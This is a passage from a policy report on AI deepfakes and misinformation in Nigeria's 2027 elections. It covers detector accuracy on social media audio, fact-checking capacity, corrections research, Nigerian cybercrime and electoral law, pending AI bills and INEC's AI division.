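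In 2024, three of the four researchers behind the Brazilian study, Ventura, Majumdar and Tucker, ran a larger version with two new colleagues before elections in India, South Africa and Brazil. *Deactivation Experiments* (Ventura and Tucker, 2025) reports that 2,426 people enrolled and 2,220 were in the final sample: 653 in India, 742 in South Africa and 825 in Brazil. For four weeks, some participants avoided media on WhatsApp and others limited their use of the app. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* gives the limit as 10 minutes a day. As in the Brazilian study, the comparison groups made the change for three days.

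Participants who cut back saw less misinformation and fewer hostile political arguments, but they also fell behind on political news. Their ability to judge whether headlines were true didn't change. Neither did their political attitudes overall, according to the paper's summary, although an early analysis had shown some effect on prejudice between groups in India. With the three countries combined, the sample was large enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.12 standard deviations, so the lack of change in belief is more convincing than in the first study. Participants also felt happier, especially if they spent the time they saved offline.

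WhatsApp may still affect politics in ways these experiments could not detect. VoxDev, which summarises development research, describes work in India suggesting that social media groups can improve voters' knowledge but may also increase polarisation. That research looked at what groups add, while the experiments tested the effect of people removing some of the content for a few weeks.

None of the experiments took place in Nigeria, where voters may have fewer other sources to compare with a WhatsApp message. The experiments also measured the combined effect of many ordinary rumours over several weeks, not the effect of a single fake on election day, and most of the 2022 rumours predate cheap voice cloning. If a cloned voice of an INEC official announces that polling has been postponed, voters who believe it for even one afternoon could miss the vote.

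## How fakes are detected and corrected

To stop a cloned announcement from keeping voters at home, someone has to recognise the fake within hours, show that it is false, and get that finding to the people who heard it. Software can help recognise the fake, but in Nigeria a few dozen journalists do most of the remaining work by hand.

### How detection software works

Developers train an audio detector on thousands of recordings labelled as genuine or fake. The software usually analyses a few seconds of sound at a time, measuring features such as how the strength of each frequency changes over time. AI speech can contain faint buzzing, unusually regular pitch or abrupt joins between sounds, many too slight for people to hear. Video detectors check for visual traces, such as lips that don't match the words or a face whose edges flicker between frames.

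The detector produces a score, and the person using it chooses a threshold for calling a clip fake. A threshold that catches more fakes also flags more genuine clips. Researchers often compare detectors by their equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine clips wrongly flagged. An EER of 1% means one mistake in every 100 clips of each kind, while 50% is no better than guessing.

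Social media apps compress audio to save data. This discards detail that listeners are unlikely to miss but a detector may rely on, and adds distortions that can look like signs of AI. Re-recording can make detection even harder. If someone plays a fake through a loudspeaker and records it on another phone, the new file also contains echo, background noise and the effects of the second microphone. *AUDDT* (2025) describes a detector that was more than 90% accurate on three standard sets of recordings but only 8.7% accurate on replayed ones. That is far worse than guessing, presumably because the detector accepted most of the replayed fakes as real.

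Poor recording quality can also make genuine clips look suspicious. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, developers trained many early detectors on high-quality media, while the cheap phones common in Africa produce much poorer pictures and video.

A detector built to find AI speech may also miss fakes made without it. Techpoint Africa's *How AI could disrupt Nigeria’s 2027 election* reports that TheCable's fact-checkers found the 2023 recording of Atiku to be a deepfake, while Dubawa reported that someone had pieced it together from his speeches. If Dubawa is right, the voice is really Atiku's, and only the joins between clips could show that the recording is fake.

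### Tests on social media clips and in other languages

Laboratory results are a poor guide to how detectors perform on social media. In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 24,529 short clips of speech by 180 politicians and celebrities from seven platforms, including Facebook, TikTok, X and YouTube. The clips were in 14 languages, and about a quarter were fake. The researchers tested 11 detectors, four of which appear here.

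| Detector | EER, laboratory recordings | EER, English clips from YouTube | EER, clips from seven platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLSR+AASIST | 0.15% | 7.25% | 49.40% |
| ALLM4ADD | 0.43% | 26.99% | 43.70% |
| ML_SSLFG | 0.45% | 5.06% | 40.49% |
| AASIST | 1.89% | 52.13% | 41.85% |

All 11 detectors had an equal error rate (EER) of roughly 40% to 50% on the new clips. Retraining XLSR+AASIST on other collections of recordings lowered its EER, but only to 27.65% at best. Language alone doesn't explain the failure, because the three detectors that Li and colleagues examined language by language had EERs between 34% and 46% on the English clips.

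The test may have been harder than a real investigation in some ways. The clips lasted about four seconds on average, while the fake Tinubu voice notes ran for 20 seconds or more, which gave a detector more audio to analyze. The researchers also classed some clips as fake partly because the words didn't fit the speaker's known views, so a few labels may be wrong. And they tested research models, not commercial products such as the one Dubawa used on the Tinubu notes. On the other hand, the collection has no clips from WhatsApp or in an African language.

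In *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) generated fake speech in 66 languages, including one African language, Swahili. They set a threshold for each of 11 detectors using existing test recordings and kept it fixed. Eight of the 11 caught fewer than half of the Swahili fakes, and the median detector caught 28%. Results were no better in English, where eight again caught fewer than half and the median was 13%. The Swahili fakes came from one speech generator and the English fakes from four, so the gap between the medians may have little to do with language.

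One detector caught 99.6% of the Swahili fakes. But at the same threshold, it had wrongly flagged about 41% of the genuine recordings used to set that threshold.

Detectors could still do worse on Nigerian speech than on English. The detector in *AUDDT* did better on languages related to those in its training data than on unrelated ones. Lois Ugbede, an assistant editor at Dubawa, told Techpoint Africa that detectors perform poorly on local languages and on code-switching, or moving between languages while speaking. Ugbede said that several organisations had tried to build local tools but had not found "a solid way around it". Code-switching is common in Nigeria, including in political speeches.

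One of the Nigerian journalists quoted in Dubawa's *The growing threat of audio deepfakes* advises colleagues to try a detection tool first on a recording they know is genuine and on one they know is AI-generated. If the tool gets either wrong, they have good reason to distrust its score for the disputed clip. The journalists also complain of conflicting results, false alarms and fees.

### The police claim of 99% accuracy

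In November 2026, Nigeria's police said they had tools that could spot deepfakes with 99% accuracy. Ncube (2026) reported the claim in *Nigeria Police Target AI Fakes Before Vote*, along with police raids on phone farms, where operators run large numbers of accounts from many phones. Ncube also noted that "key gaps remain".

The figure is believable as a laboratory result. XLSR+AASIST was 99.7% accurate on the laboratory recordings in the table above, but only 27% accurate on Li and colleagues' social media clips.

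Accuracy also depends on how many of the test clips are fake. About 74% of Li and colleagues' clips were genuine, so a tool that labelled every clip genuine would be 74% accurate without detecting a single fake. One retrained version of XLSR+AASIST was 74.9% accurate, but its other scores imply that it detected only about 4% of the fakes. The version with 27% accuracy flagged about 97% of the fakes, but also about 97% of the genuine clips.

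A commercial result from the same month as the police claim has a similar weakness. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports 99.70% accuracy on 346,307 English and Chinese recordings, of which 89% were fake. That leaves about 1,040 mistakes. If nearly all of them were genuine recordings flagged as fake, the tool's false alarm rate would be about 2.8%.

The company also estimates that its detector would miss about one fake in 1,200 on a platform handling voice notes. But its EER across all 13 languages in the test was 0.23%, which corresponds to one missed fake in about 435. A different threshold could produce the lower miss rate, but would probably also cause more false alarms. The recordings also came from a research collection, and Li and colleagues point out that such collections often lack the distortions that social media adds.

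Even if the police tools were right 99% of the time on both genuine and fake clips, many of the clips they flag could be genuine. Suppose the police check 10,000 clips, of which 100 are fake. The tools would flag 99 of the fakes and 1% of the 9,900 genuine clips, which is another 99. Half of the 198 flagged clips would therefore be genuine.

| Accuracy on both kinds of clip | Fakes among 10,000 clips | Fakes flagged | Genuine clips flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
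|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 99% | 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 92% |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 3,960 | 1.5% |

The error rate in the last row is close to the best equal error rate that Li and colleagues found among the 11 original detectors. A police unit using such a tool to scan public posts would spend nearly all its time checking genuine clips.

A detector is more useful on clips that people already have reason to doubt, because a larger share of them will be fake. The same tool could therefore work reasonably well for a fact-checking tipline and badly for mass monitoring. A detector also can't show who made a fake. In the Tinubu case, the dispute over the arrest was about whether the suspect had created the recording or only shared it, which an authenticity score could not settle.

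### Provenance marks

A provenance mark records where a file came from. Many camera makers and software companies use a standard called C2PA. A device or program that follows the standard attaches a record of how it made or edited the file and signs the record with a secret digital key. Anyone with suitable software can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has since altered the file. Google's SynthID instead makes tiny changes to the pixels or sound of AI-generated content, forming a pattern that Google's software can recognise.

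A detector estimates how likely it is that a clip is fake from how it looks or sounds, while a valid signature is direct evidence of who signed the file. A missing signature doesn't show that a clip is fake, because most genuine recordings don't have one. Screenshots and re-recordings lose the signed C2PA record, and many apps remove it during upload. SynthID watermarks often survive compression, but they identify only content from tools that use them.

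Marks are therefore most useful for proving that something is genuine. According to allAfrica, INEC has set up an AI division to deal with manipulated content. INEC could also sign its video announcements so that journalists could check them. This would help ordinary voters less, because the signature disappears when a video reaches a WhatsApp group.

### The people who check claims

Many of the Nigerian organisations that check political claims work together in the Nigerian Fact-Checkers' Coalition, formed in June 2022. Its members include Dubawa, which the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development set up; FactCheckHub, which belongs to the International Centre for Investigative Reporting; Africa Check, which works in several African countries; and CableCheck, the fact-checking team of the newspaper TheCable.

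For the governorship election in Osun State on 15 August 2026, the coalition opened an online situation room on 12 August and a physical one in the FCT. According to Dubawa's *#OsunDecides2026* (2026), staff looked for false claims, the public sent in others by WhatsApp or email, and observers in Osun helped check what was happening there. The coalition then shared its findings through its members and local partners.

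Fact-checkers mostly use ordinary reporting methods. In 2023, supporters of Olumide Oworu, an actor and supposed candidate for the legislature in Lagos State, shared pictures of him covered in blood and blamed his opponents. The coalition found that he had earlier posted one of the pictures on Instagram with a caption saying it came from a film production, according to Nieman Lab's *The Nigeria Fact-Checkers’ Coalition showed how collaborative journalism can work* (2023).

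Forged result sheets may become a bigger problem in 2027. Mayowa Tijani, a fact-checker at TheCable, warned in the Techpoint Africa article that AI could now produce one with realistic handwriting. A checker could compare it with the image on INEC's results portal, but only if the real sheet had been uploaded. On the night of the 2023 presidential vote, the portal had nothing to compare such a forgery with.

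The fact-checking teams are small. The Reuters Institute (2023) reported that during the 2023 campaign CableCheck had eight full-time journalists and Dubawa's editor worked with ten. The Centre for Democracy and Development (CDD), a research and advocacy group with its own fact-checking team, had between 12 and 20. Nieman Lab reported that the whole coalition had 31 dedicated fact-checkers. If it has the same number in 2027, each fact-checker would have about 500 candidates to cover.

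Those 31 people checked 127 claims over six days of the 2023 presidential and governorship elections. If all of them worked every day, that averages about one and a half working days per claim. An easy claim probably took an hour or two, and a hard one much longer.

A finished check can take days to appear. The dates of Dubawa's audience figures show that it published its check of the Tinubu voice notes at least two days after the TikTok post, and its check of the image of Obi with Abacha at least eight days after the image appeared. During debates and voting in 2023, FactCheckHub also published "live-checks" as soon as it could disprove a statement. A wrong statistic is easier to disprove quickly than a voice note. Tijani told Techpoint Africa that checking audio depends heavily on people because few developers are building tools for it.

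CDD later added a chatbot through which people could report claims from WhatsApp and Facebook. The chatbot received an average of 15 reports a day during election periods, according to mySociety (2025), a British civic technology organisation. A year after the launch, CDD had produced just over 300 fact-checks, or fewer than one a day. Some reports were probably duplicates or not worth checking, so the gap doesn't mean that most went unanswered. But tens of millions of people in Nigeria use WhatsApp, so 15 reports a day suggests that very few people report what they see.

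CDD's fact-checking website attracted about 300,000 viewers a month, and its posts on Twitter, now X, had more than five million views over the 2023 election period. Even if all 300,000 were different registered voters, they would be only 0.3% of the register. Radio can reach many more people. In a student project, freelance journalist Peace Oladipo found that radio stations in Ekiti State used the coalition's checks because they lacked the time and skills to do their own.

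### Fact-checks in Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Pidgin

In a passage quoted by TechCabal, SBM calls the shortage of fact-checking and monitoring in Nigerian languages "more of a vacuum than a gap".

For fact-checking, "vacuum" is wrong, since Nigerian organisations have published checks in all four languages:

- CableCheck translated checks into Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Pidgin for the 2023 election, recorded spoken versions and worked with radio stations to broadcast them.
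- Dubawa sends audio versions in Hausa and Igbo to WhatsApp communities, whose members can also report claims.
- Dubawa has a Yoruba section on its website that runs to 13 pages of articles.
- TheCable has launched Pidgin Check, with a reporter as its presenter.

FactCheckAfrica offers an AI tool that answers in Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, according to TheCable's *FactCheckAfrica becomes verified signatory of International Fact Checking Network*.

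SBM's description of fact-checkers as working "predominantly" in English is probably fair. Much of their work in Nigerian languages is translation of checks first written in English, and much of it isn't about politics. One of Dubawa's Yoruba articles is about whether drinking okra water in the morning cures diabetes. Two articles in its Hausa section, both from December 2023, cover a man who supposedly paid off phone customers' debts and a marriage scam involving Canadian citizenship. The site's counter showed seven views for one and two for the other. Publishing a translation clearly doesn't guarantee an audience, though the counter may have missed earlier readers and WhatsApp audio could reach many more people.

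Translating finished checks also doesn't help fact-checkers find false claims that circulate only in Igbo or Hausa. Dubawa's AI transcription tool could speed up work on voice notes. One journalist told the investigative reporting network GIJN that the tool had accurately transcribed a conversation in Nigerian English and Pidgin, but another journalist had to transcribe a clip by hand because it mixed English and Hausa.

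SBM's claim that INEC monitors almost entirely in English is harder to test. Regulators who met in Lagos in 2026, including INEC, discussed "inadequate moderation in local languages" as one of several structural problems, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Lagos Meeting of Nigerian Regulators on Information Integrity* (2026). That supports SBM's general concern, but moderation is mainly the platforms' job, so the discussion doesn't show which languages INEC's own staff monitor.

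### Whether corrections change what people believe

The most relevant evidence comes from experiments that the American political scientists Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood ran in 2020 in Nigeria, South Africa, Argentina and Britain. They tested 22 fact-checks. Some participants saw a false claim, some saw the claim followed by a fact-check, and a comparison group saw neither. Across the four countries, fact-checks reduced belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale. Seeing a false claim without a correction raised belief by less than 0.07 points. Most of the fact-checks' effects were still measurable more than two weeks later.

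On those averages, a fact-check would need to reach only about one in eight of the people who saw a false claim to cancel out its overall effect on belief. This is too optimistic for a real election. The researchers showed participants the fact-check, but the people most convinced by a WhatsApp rumour may be the least likely to see one. The experiments also predate cheap voice cloning.

Two other African studies tested corrections on WhatsApp. In Zimbabwe in 2020, researchers worked with a civil society organisation to send messages about COVID-19 misinformation to its 27,000 subscribers, varying at random when people received them. Among 864 people surveyed, the messages raised scores on factual questions by 0.26 standard deviations. In South Africa, researchers encouraged people to follow regular fact-checks, sent as text messages or podcasts, for six months. These participants became better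 at recognising false claims they had not seen before, especially if they received short texts. Nigerian fact-checkers have good reasons to use audio for people who can't read easily, but the South African result suggests sending a short text as well.

The Zimbabwean subscribers had chosen to hear from the organisation, so they probably trusted it already. Nigerian fact-checkers can't count on that trust during a campaign. ICIR expects politicians and their supporters to dismiss corrections as partisan before the 2027 elections and to accuse fact-checkers of serving political or foreign interests.

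Corrections may also influence the politicians who make false claims. FactCheckHub's editor told the Reuters Institute that Obi withdrew some of his figures after several fact-checks, and that Tinubu corrected a claim that voter cards expire. Both examples come from the organisation that did the checking, and they involve politicians, who have reputations to protect, unlike anonymous accounts that use cloned voices.

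Fact-checkers can predict some fakes and prepare responses in advance. Before the 2023 vote, CDD published explainers called "Fact Shields" on subjects it expected people to lie about. An explainer on how INEC announces a postponement, broadcast in several languages in the week before the vote, could reach voters before anyone fakes an announcement.

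## What Nigerian law and the election commission can do

Correcting a fake doesn't stop its maker from producing another. SBM Intelligence calls Nigeria's legal and regulatory framework "structurally unprepared", partly because legislators drafted the Cybercrimes Act before deepfakes existed. The Act is from 2015 and the word "deepfake" from 2017, so the order is right. But a law against forgery doesn't have to name the forger's tools, and several existing offences fit a cloned voice fairly well. The bigger gaps are in platforms' legal duties and how quickly anyone can act.

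Others share SBM's view. After the fake Tinubu recording spread, Development Diaries described Nigeria's laws as "largely unprepared". In April, African Liberty's *Safeguarding Nigeria's Elections in the AI Era* (2026) had argued that governance was not keeping pace with AI-generated videos and cloned voices.

### The Cybercrimes Act

Three sections of the Act could apply to a political deepfake:

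- Section 13, on forgery, covers anyone who uses a computer to enter or alter data and produces something inauthentic, intending other people to treat it as genuine. The penalty is at least three years in prison, a fine of at least ₦7 million, or both.
- Section 22, on impersonation, covers anyone who fraudulently impersonates another person to gain an advantage or to harm somebody. The penalty is up to five years in prison, a fine of up to ₦7 million, or both.
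- Section 24, on false messages, covers anyone who sends a message they know to be false in order to cause a breakdown of law and order or threaten life. The penalty is up to three years in prison, a fine of up to ₦7 million, or both.

The 2015 version of Section 24 covered false messages meant to cause annoyance, inconvenience, insult or "needless anxiety", and separately banned "grossly offensive" ones. Legislators narrowed the section considerably in February 2024 but did not add deepfakes to the Act, even though AI-made videos had already circulated in one presidential campaign. That omission supports SBM's view better than the date of the original Act does.

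How well these offences fit the fake Tinubu voice notes depends on the maker's motive. Femi Folorunsho, the content creator who traced the clip, concluded that an anonymous page had used it to attract clicks. If so, a charge under section 24 would probably fail, because the maker wasn't trying to cause disorder. An impersonation charge looks more promising, since the advantage sought could be money. Forgery may be the easiest charge to prove, because prosecutors would mainly have to show that the maker wanted people to take the voice for Tinubu's.

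All three offences require knowledge or dishonesty, so people who forward a fake because they believe it commit none of them. This protects people who make honest mistakes, but it also means courts can do little under the Act about the thousands who spread a fake, even if they can punish whoever started it.

The police and the Department of State Services (DSS), the domestic intelligence agency, investigate these offences, and the Federal High Court tries them. Internet companies must keep subscriber and traffic records for two years and give them to investigators on request. The Act doesn't require the companies to look for fakes or remove them.

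| Fake | Offence that fits best | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice of a candidate "confessing" | Forgery or impersonation | Finding the maker |
| Cloned voice of an INEC official postponing the vote | Forgery or impersonation | Acting within hours |
| AI-made news report with invented soldiers | Forgery, or a false message if the maker wanted violence | Proving the maker's purpose |
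| AI image of an inflated crowd | Forgery, in theory | The campaign can call it an illustration |
| Old rally video with a new caption | False message, but only if the purpose was disorder | The video itself is genuine |

The table follows the Act's wording, which a court could interpret differently. The last row matters in practice because much of the false campaign content that fact-checkers have documented since July is old footage.

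### Election law, data protection and the platform code

The other three sets of rules differ mainly in whom they reach.

| Rules | What they forbid or require | Who enforces them | Penalty | Whom they reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral Act 2026, sections 95–97 | No inciting, abusive or slanderous campaigning, thuggery or private armed guards at rallies | Police and INEC's lawyers | Individuals: up to ₦5 million or 12 months in prison. Parties: up to ₦10 million for a first breach | Makers and sharers who are campaigning; not platforms |
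| Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023 | Personal data must be accurate and lawfully used | Nigeria Data Protection Commission | Up to ₦2 million or 2% of annual revenue, whichever is greater; the first figure is ₦10 million for major data users | Makers and platforms; rarely an ordinary sharer |
| Code of practice for online platforms, 2022 | Platforms must remove unlawful content after official notice | National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) | Treated as a breach of the agency's founding Act | Platforms only |

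The figures for the Electoral Act come from INEC's chairman, Amupitan, who gave them on 2 December, as Onah (2026) reported in *INEC tasks CSOs, media on misinformation to reduce tension*. The sections he cited govern how people campaign. They would probably cover a deepfake that slanders a candidate, but not a calm, false announcement that voting has moved to Sunday, because it isn't abusive.

Two offences in the previous Act (2022) are more useful against fakes. One covered publishing false statements about a candidate's character without good reason to believe them, with a fine of up to ₦100,000 or six months in prison. The other set a three-year prison sentence for knowingly publishing a false election result. If the 2026 Act keeps the second offence, it would cover a cloned broadcast that declares a false result, one of the fakes Amupitan warned about in December.

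Data protection law offers a slower and less direct remedy. A recording of someone's voice is personal data, and so, arguably, is a clone made from it. The Act says that personal data must not be misleading, and people can ask for misleading data to be erased. A candidate could therefore complain to the data protection commission about the maker of a clone or a platform that kept it online. The commission has acted against large foreign companies. In February 2025 it fined Meta $32.8 million over its use of Nigerians' data for advertising, and they later settled. But such cases take months or years, and the Act makes exceptions for journalism and artistic work, so the maker of a clone could claim it was satire.

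The platform code mentions deepfakes alongside revenge porn, in a clause on humiliating content posted without a person's consent. Its general duties matter more for political fakes. Platforms must act when a court or authorised agency notifies them of unlawful content, and they must use fact-checkers to identify disinformation aimed at Nigerians. Companies including Google, Microsoft and TikTok reported about 59 million removals to NITDA for 2024, covering every kind of violation. Official notices do little against fakes in encrypted WhatsApp groups.

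The penalty for breaching the code is tiny. Under NITDA's founding Act, the usual fine for a first offence is ₦200,000. A large platform has more reason to fear being blocked in Nigeria, as Twitter was for seven months from June 2021.

"Structurally unprepared" is therefore too sweeping for the criminal law, but fair for the rules on platforms and the speed of enforcement. Police made an arrest eight days after the Tinubu recording appeared on TikTok, and people still dispute whether the person arrested made it. A fake announcement on the morning of 16 January could keep people from voting long before an investigation began.

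### AI bills before the National Assembly

SBM says the pending AI Commission bill, presumably SB731, "lacks enforcement provisions". SB731 reached the Senate on 25 February 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Artificial Intelligence Commission (Establishment) Bill, 2025 (SB731)*, the bill would create a body to govern the responsible use of AI, and it has not advanced since its introduction. IAPP's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* describes the commission's role as overseeing AI development. Neither description specifies whether the commission could fine or prosecute anyone, so the enforcement claim rests on SBM's own reading of the bill.

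Enforcement powers might not help much against election fakes, because a commission of this kind would deal mostly with organisations that develop or deploy AI. Someone who clones a voice on a laptop with a foreign tool is hard to find and has no licence to revoke.

The National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill has gone further, passing its second reading on 8 July 2025, according to News Express' *Senate moves to legalise AI, E-Governance* (2025). A year later its sponsor, Senator Shuaib Salisu, said it was in its third reading and would pass "in the next few weeks", according to THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026). The Senate then adjourned until September, and in December Amupitan still cited the Electoral Act when he warned parties about penalties.

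Much of the 78-page bill covers electronic contracts, signatures and public records. Its AI provisions sort systems into four or five categories with different conditions for deployment, and would also apply to providers outside Nigeria. Even if Tinubu signed the bill before January, it could hardly affect this election, because regulators would need time to write detailed rules and companies would need time to comply.

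Other proposals are even less relevant to election fakes:

- A House bill from November 2023, sponsored by Sada Soli, would create a National Artificial Intelligence Council and require a licence for anyone developing or using AI, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria's AI bill proposes mandatory registration and licensing for developers and users* (2025). Taken literally, this would mean licensing every student who asks a chatbot about homework.
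- SB 763 would set up an AI research and innovation centre in Omuo-Ekiti, in the sponsor's own senatorial district. ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria advances bill to establish AI, innovation hub* reported that it had passed its second reading.
- In July 2026, senators discussed offices for social media platforms, as Ogundapo (2026), in *NASS Roundup*, noted. The 2022 code already tells large platforms to register in Nigeria and appoint a contact person, so a law on offices would mostly strengthen an existing duty.

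In December 2024 the National Assembly combined the AI bills introduced since 2021 for a joint second reading, according to IAPP. New bills followed within three months, including SB731. Legislators want to regulate AI, but they haven't agreed on what to control.

### Laws against falsehood and their use against critics

SBM wants stronger enforcement, but many Nigerian journalists have more reason to fear enforcement than a lack of it. In March 2022 the court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, ruled that section 24 of the Cybercrimes Act violated freedom of expression and ordered Nigeria to change it. The 2024 amendment followed, but arrests and prosecutions under the Act continued:

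- In May 2024 police held Daniel Ojukwu, a reporter at the Foundation for Investigative Journalism, for more than a week. He had written about a presidential aide's handling of money for a school project.
- In December 2024 police brought cybercrime charges against Dele Farotimi, a lawyer and activist, over a book that accused a prominent lawyer of corrupting judges. Prosecutors dropped the case early the next year.
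- In September 2025 the DSS charged Omoyele Sowore, an activist who had twice run for president, after he called Tinubu a criminal on X and Facebook.

Two of these cases were about reporting or a book on powerful people, the third was about an insult, and none involved a deepfake. All three began after the amendment, so the narrower wording has not prevented such cases.

The government's most substantial reply is the amendment, which removed the vaguest wording. In Sowore's case, the DSS argued that the post was false and meant to cause a breakdown of law and order, which the amended section requires for an offence. A court can reject such an argument, but a reporter who has spent a week in a cell has already suffered much of the punishment, and other reporters will have seen the risk.

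The Tinubu recording shows how a tougher law against sharing fakes could lead to the prosecution of innocent people. The president's adviser demanded the prosecution of VeryDarkMan, a critic who had not shared the recording, and fact-checkers had to clear him. They might not have investigated if he had been less famous.

In *2027 Polls and AI-mediated Threats*, Ololajulo (2026) argues the opposite. He expects party workers to produce fake evidence of rigging, fake INEC press releases and false claims of victory, and argues that Nigerians too often invoke free speech to excuse deliberate lies. He wants new laws if existing ones don't punish AI-driven disinformation. But he also says that real evidence of vote buying and altered result sheets should circulate freely. On election night, police would have to decide whether a voter's video was real evidence or disinformation, often without knowing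 if it was real.

A narrower offence, covering only knowingly false statements about when, where and how to vote, would avoid some of this danger. Anyone can check such statements against INEC's published timetable, so a prosecutor would not have to prove what a president said in private or that an insult was unfair. The offence would not have covered the Tinubu recording, but that recording was less likely to stop people from voting than false voting information would be.

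According to allAfrica, the Inspector-General of Police, Olatunji Disu, and media experts told journalists in Lagos in December that fake results, recycled videos and politically motivated misinformation could threaten national security. Their advice to verify before publishing is sensible, but politicians might also use the label "politically motivated misinformation" for accurate stories that embarrass them. allAfrica also reported that Norway's ambassador, at a summit in Abuja on 25 November, asked that journalists and fact-checkers be able to work without intimidation.

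### INEC's AI programme

INEC created its AI Division within its information technology department in May 2025 and has introduced it to the public several times since. Amupitan spoke of it in October, November and December 2026, and allAfrica headlined one report "INEC Sets Up AI Unit" eighteen months after the division was created. Readers could easily mistake this one small organisational change for several new measures.

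The division's mandate extends beyond fighting fakes to using AI for better decisions and voter engagement, among other purposes, according to TechCabal's *Road to 2027* (2025). The profile on Arizona State University's website describes the division as an advisory body for all of INEC. It develops proposals, which a technology committee reviews and the full commission must approve. That process is reasonable for buying software but too slow for responding to new fakes.

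SBM counts the March 2026 workshop among the first steps towards a system for dealing with AI misinformation. But according to Ololajulo, the workshop was about a framework for how INEC itself adopts AI to run elections. Such rules can stop INEC from using a faulty tool, but they place no duties on parties, platforms or forgers. INEC was still finalising the framework in mid-October, with help from the International Foundation for Electoral Systems. Onah reported that by 2 December Amupitan was describing it as having five pillars and mandatory human oversight.

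INEC's AI plan for 2025 to 2027 has four pilot projects, two of which are directly relevant to fakes. The INEC Disinformation Detection Platform would scan social media and news sites, flag suspicious content and alert fact-checkers and election observers. AskINEC is a chatbot that answers voters' questions using relevant passages from INEC-approved documents, which should reduce the risk that it invents a polling date. INEC planned to launch it in English and add Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Pidgin later.

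| System | Purpose | Status in early 2026 | What Amupitan said in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric matching | Find duplicate voter registrations | In use | In use |
| Checks on result sheets | Catch errors before officials add up votes | INEC was introducing AI checks | AI "could" help find errors |
| Logistics planning | Predict needs and choose delivery routes | Under consideration | INEC had tested some systems in recent elections |
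| AskINEC | Answer voters' questions | Demonstration available | Not among the systems he was reported as describing |
| Disinformation Detection Platform | Find and flag false content | In development | Not among the systems he was reported as describing |

The October statements come from allAfrica's account of a long speech in which Amupitan covered INEC's technology, including downloadable voter cards. Later reports also mention a partnership with the National Orientation Agency, the government's public information body, to reach remote communities. They describe INEC as strengthening its ability to detect fakes, which suggests the detection platform was not yet ready.

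In July, TechCabal wrote that the unit had "yet to launch any major programmes", and in early December it still seemed to have launched none against disinformation. INEC's best-established AI system is its biometric software. About three years before INEC created the unit, this software had processed about 12.3 million new registrations from 2021 and 2022 and identified 2.78 million invalid entries, almost a quarter of the total.

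That system may also miss AI-generated faces. It compares faces and fingerprints with others on the register to find people who registered twice. An AI-generated face belongs to no real person, so it may match nothing and pass as a new voter. This could help explain how suspicious photographs got into the preliminary register in Etsako West, in Edo State. According to allAfrica, INEC's technology director, Lawrence Bayode, linked some of them to registration officers with access to the system. If he's right, the staff were a more serious problem than the software. INEC said it would check and correct the register before certifying it.

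### What INEC's chairman said about AI

Amupitan has called AI-driven disinformation one of the most serious threats to the credibility of the 2027 election, but has also said that AI will not decide it. The warning came in a speech that Sani Adams, a national commissioner, delivered for him on 2 September, the date given in OECD's *INEC Warns of AI-Driven Disinformation Threat to 2027 Nigerian Elections* (2026). Arise News reported that he warned of microtargeting as well as fabricated videos. In microtargeting, a campaign sends different and even contradictory messages to small groups of voters, so few people see all its promises.

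On 14 October, Amupitan asked whether algorithms would decide the 2027 vote and answered that they "will not and must never" do so, because the choice belongs to Nigerians. A headline carried by allAfrica reduced this to "Ai Won't Decide Outcome". But "must never" expresses a principle rather than a forecast, and he said in the same speech that AI would "undeniably shape" the information voters use to make their choices. He was also talking about INEC's own use of AI. According to allAfrica's other account of the speech, the law still requires people, not software, to add up and declare the results.

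The two statements are therefore compatible. AI can damage trust in an election without determining the winner, and INEC does not need to know how a cloned voice might affect turnout to promise that no algorithm will count the votes. In November Amupitan added that AI "is not an enemy of democracy", pointing to its use in voter registration and planning.

By December his warnings were more specific. He said synthetic audio could falsely announce that voting had been postponed or a polling unit moved, and cloned broadcasts could declare premature results. Suleiman (2026), in *INEC urges media to amplify truth as AI misinformation mounts*, reported him as saying that such tools are "routinely deployed" to confuse people about voting procedures. He seems to have given too little evidence for "routinely", since the best-known Nigerian fakes so far have been about politicians, crowds and violence.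 Still, fakes about voting procedures are the ones INEC is best placed to correct, because it sets the procedures and knows at once whether an announcement is genuine.

Amupitan also spoke of a coordinated effort to erode confidence in INEC through falsehoods, conspiracy theories and deepfakes, and he objected to "blaming the umpire before the ball is kicked". He said INEC welcomed criticism based on verified facts. But many Nigerians distrust the commission because the presidential result sheets failed to upload in 2023. When INEC mentions distrust and deepfakes together, it risks making reasonable doubts look like part of a plot. Amupitan handled this better in his September speech, when he admitted that technology had become a source of doubt in 2023 and promised to answer disinformation with better and faster information, not by restricting journalism or dissent.

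### SBM's recommendations and the response so far

SBM wanted regulators and technology companies to agree on how to identify and handle synthetic political content before campaigning intensified. INEC, Microsoft and TikTok were among the partners in the forum on AI and democracy where Amupitan spoke on 14 October, eight weeks after presidential campaigning began. Such talks can give INEC a contact to call on election day, which may be more useful than a general policy. But the forum isn't the agreement SBM wanted, and Amupitan's reported remarks included no deadline for platforms to remove a fake INEC announcement.

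According to TechCabal, SBM also called for fact-checking groups to expand across the regions and build AI detection into their work. The fact-checkers' coalition ran situation rooms for the Osun election in August, and Dubawa already uses detection software, but neither is evidence of a larger staff. Detectors perform badly on social media clips, so more software may not be the best use of scarce money. An extra reporter who speaks Igbo or Hausa would probably find more false claims than more software would.

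SBM's criticism of English-only monitoring implies that INEC should also work in more languages. AskINEC's extra languages were still only planned in early 2026. The partnership with the National Orientation Agency could help sooner, because correcting a rumour in a village requires a trusted speaker and perhaps a radio station, but no new software.

Finally, SBM asked for organised, funded action with deadlines before January 2027. In September, Amupitan set out five aims:

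- planning technology and public communication together
- a team that can answer falsehoods within the same news cycle
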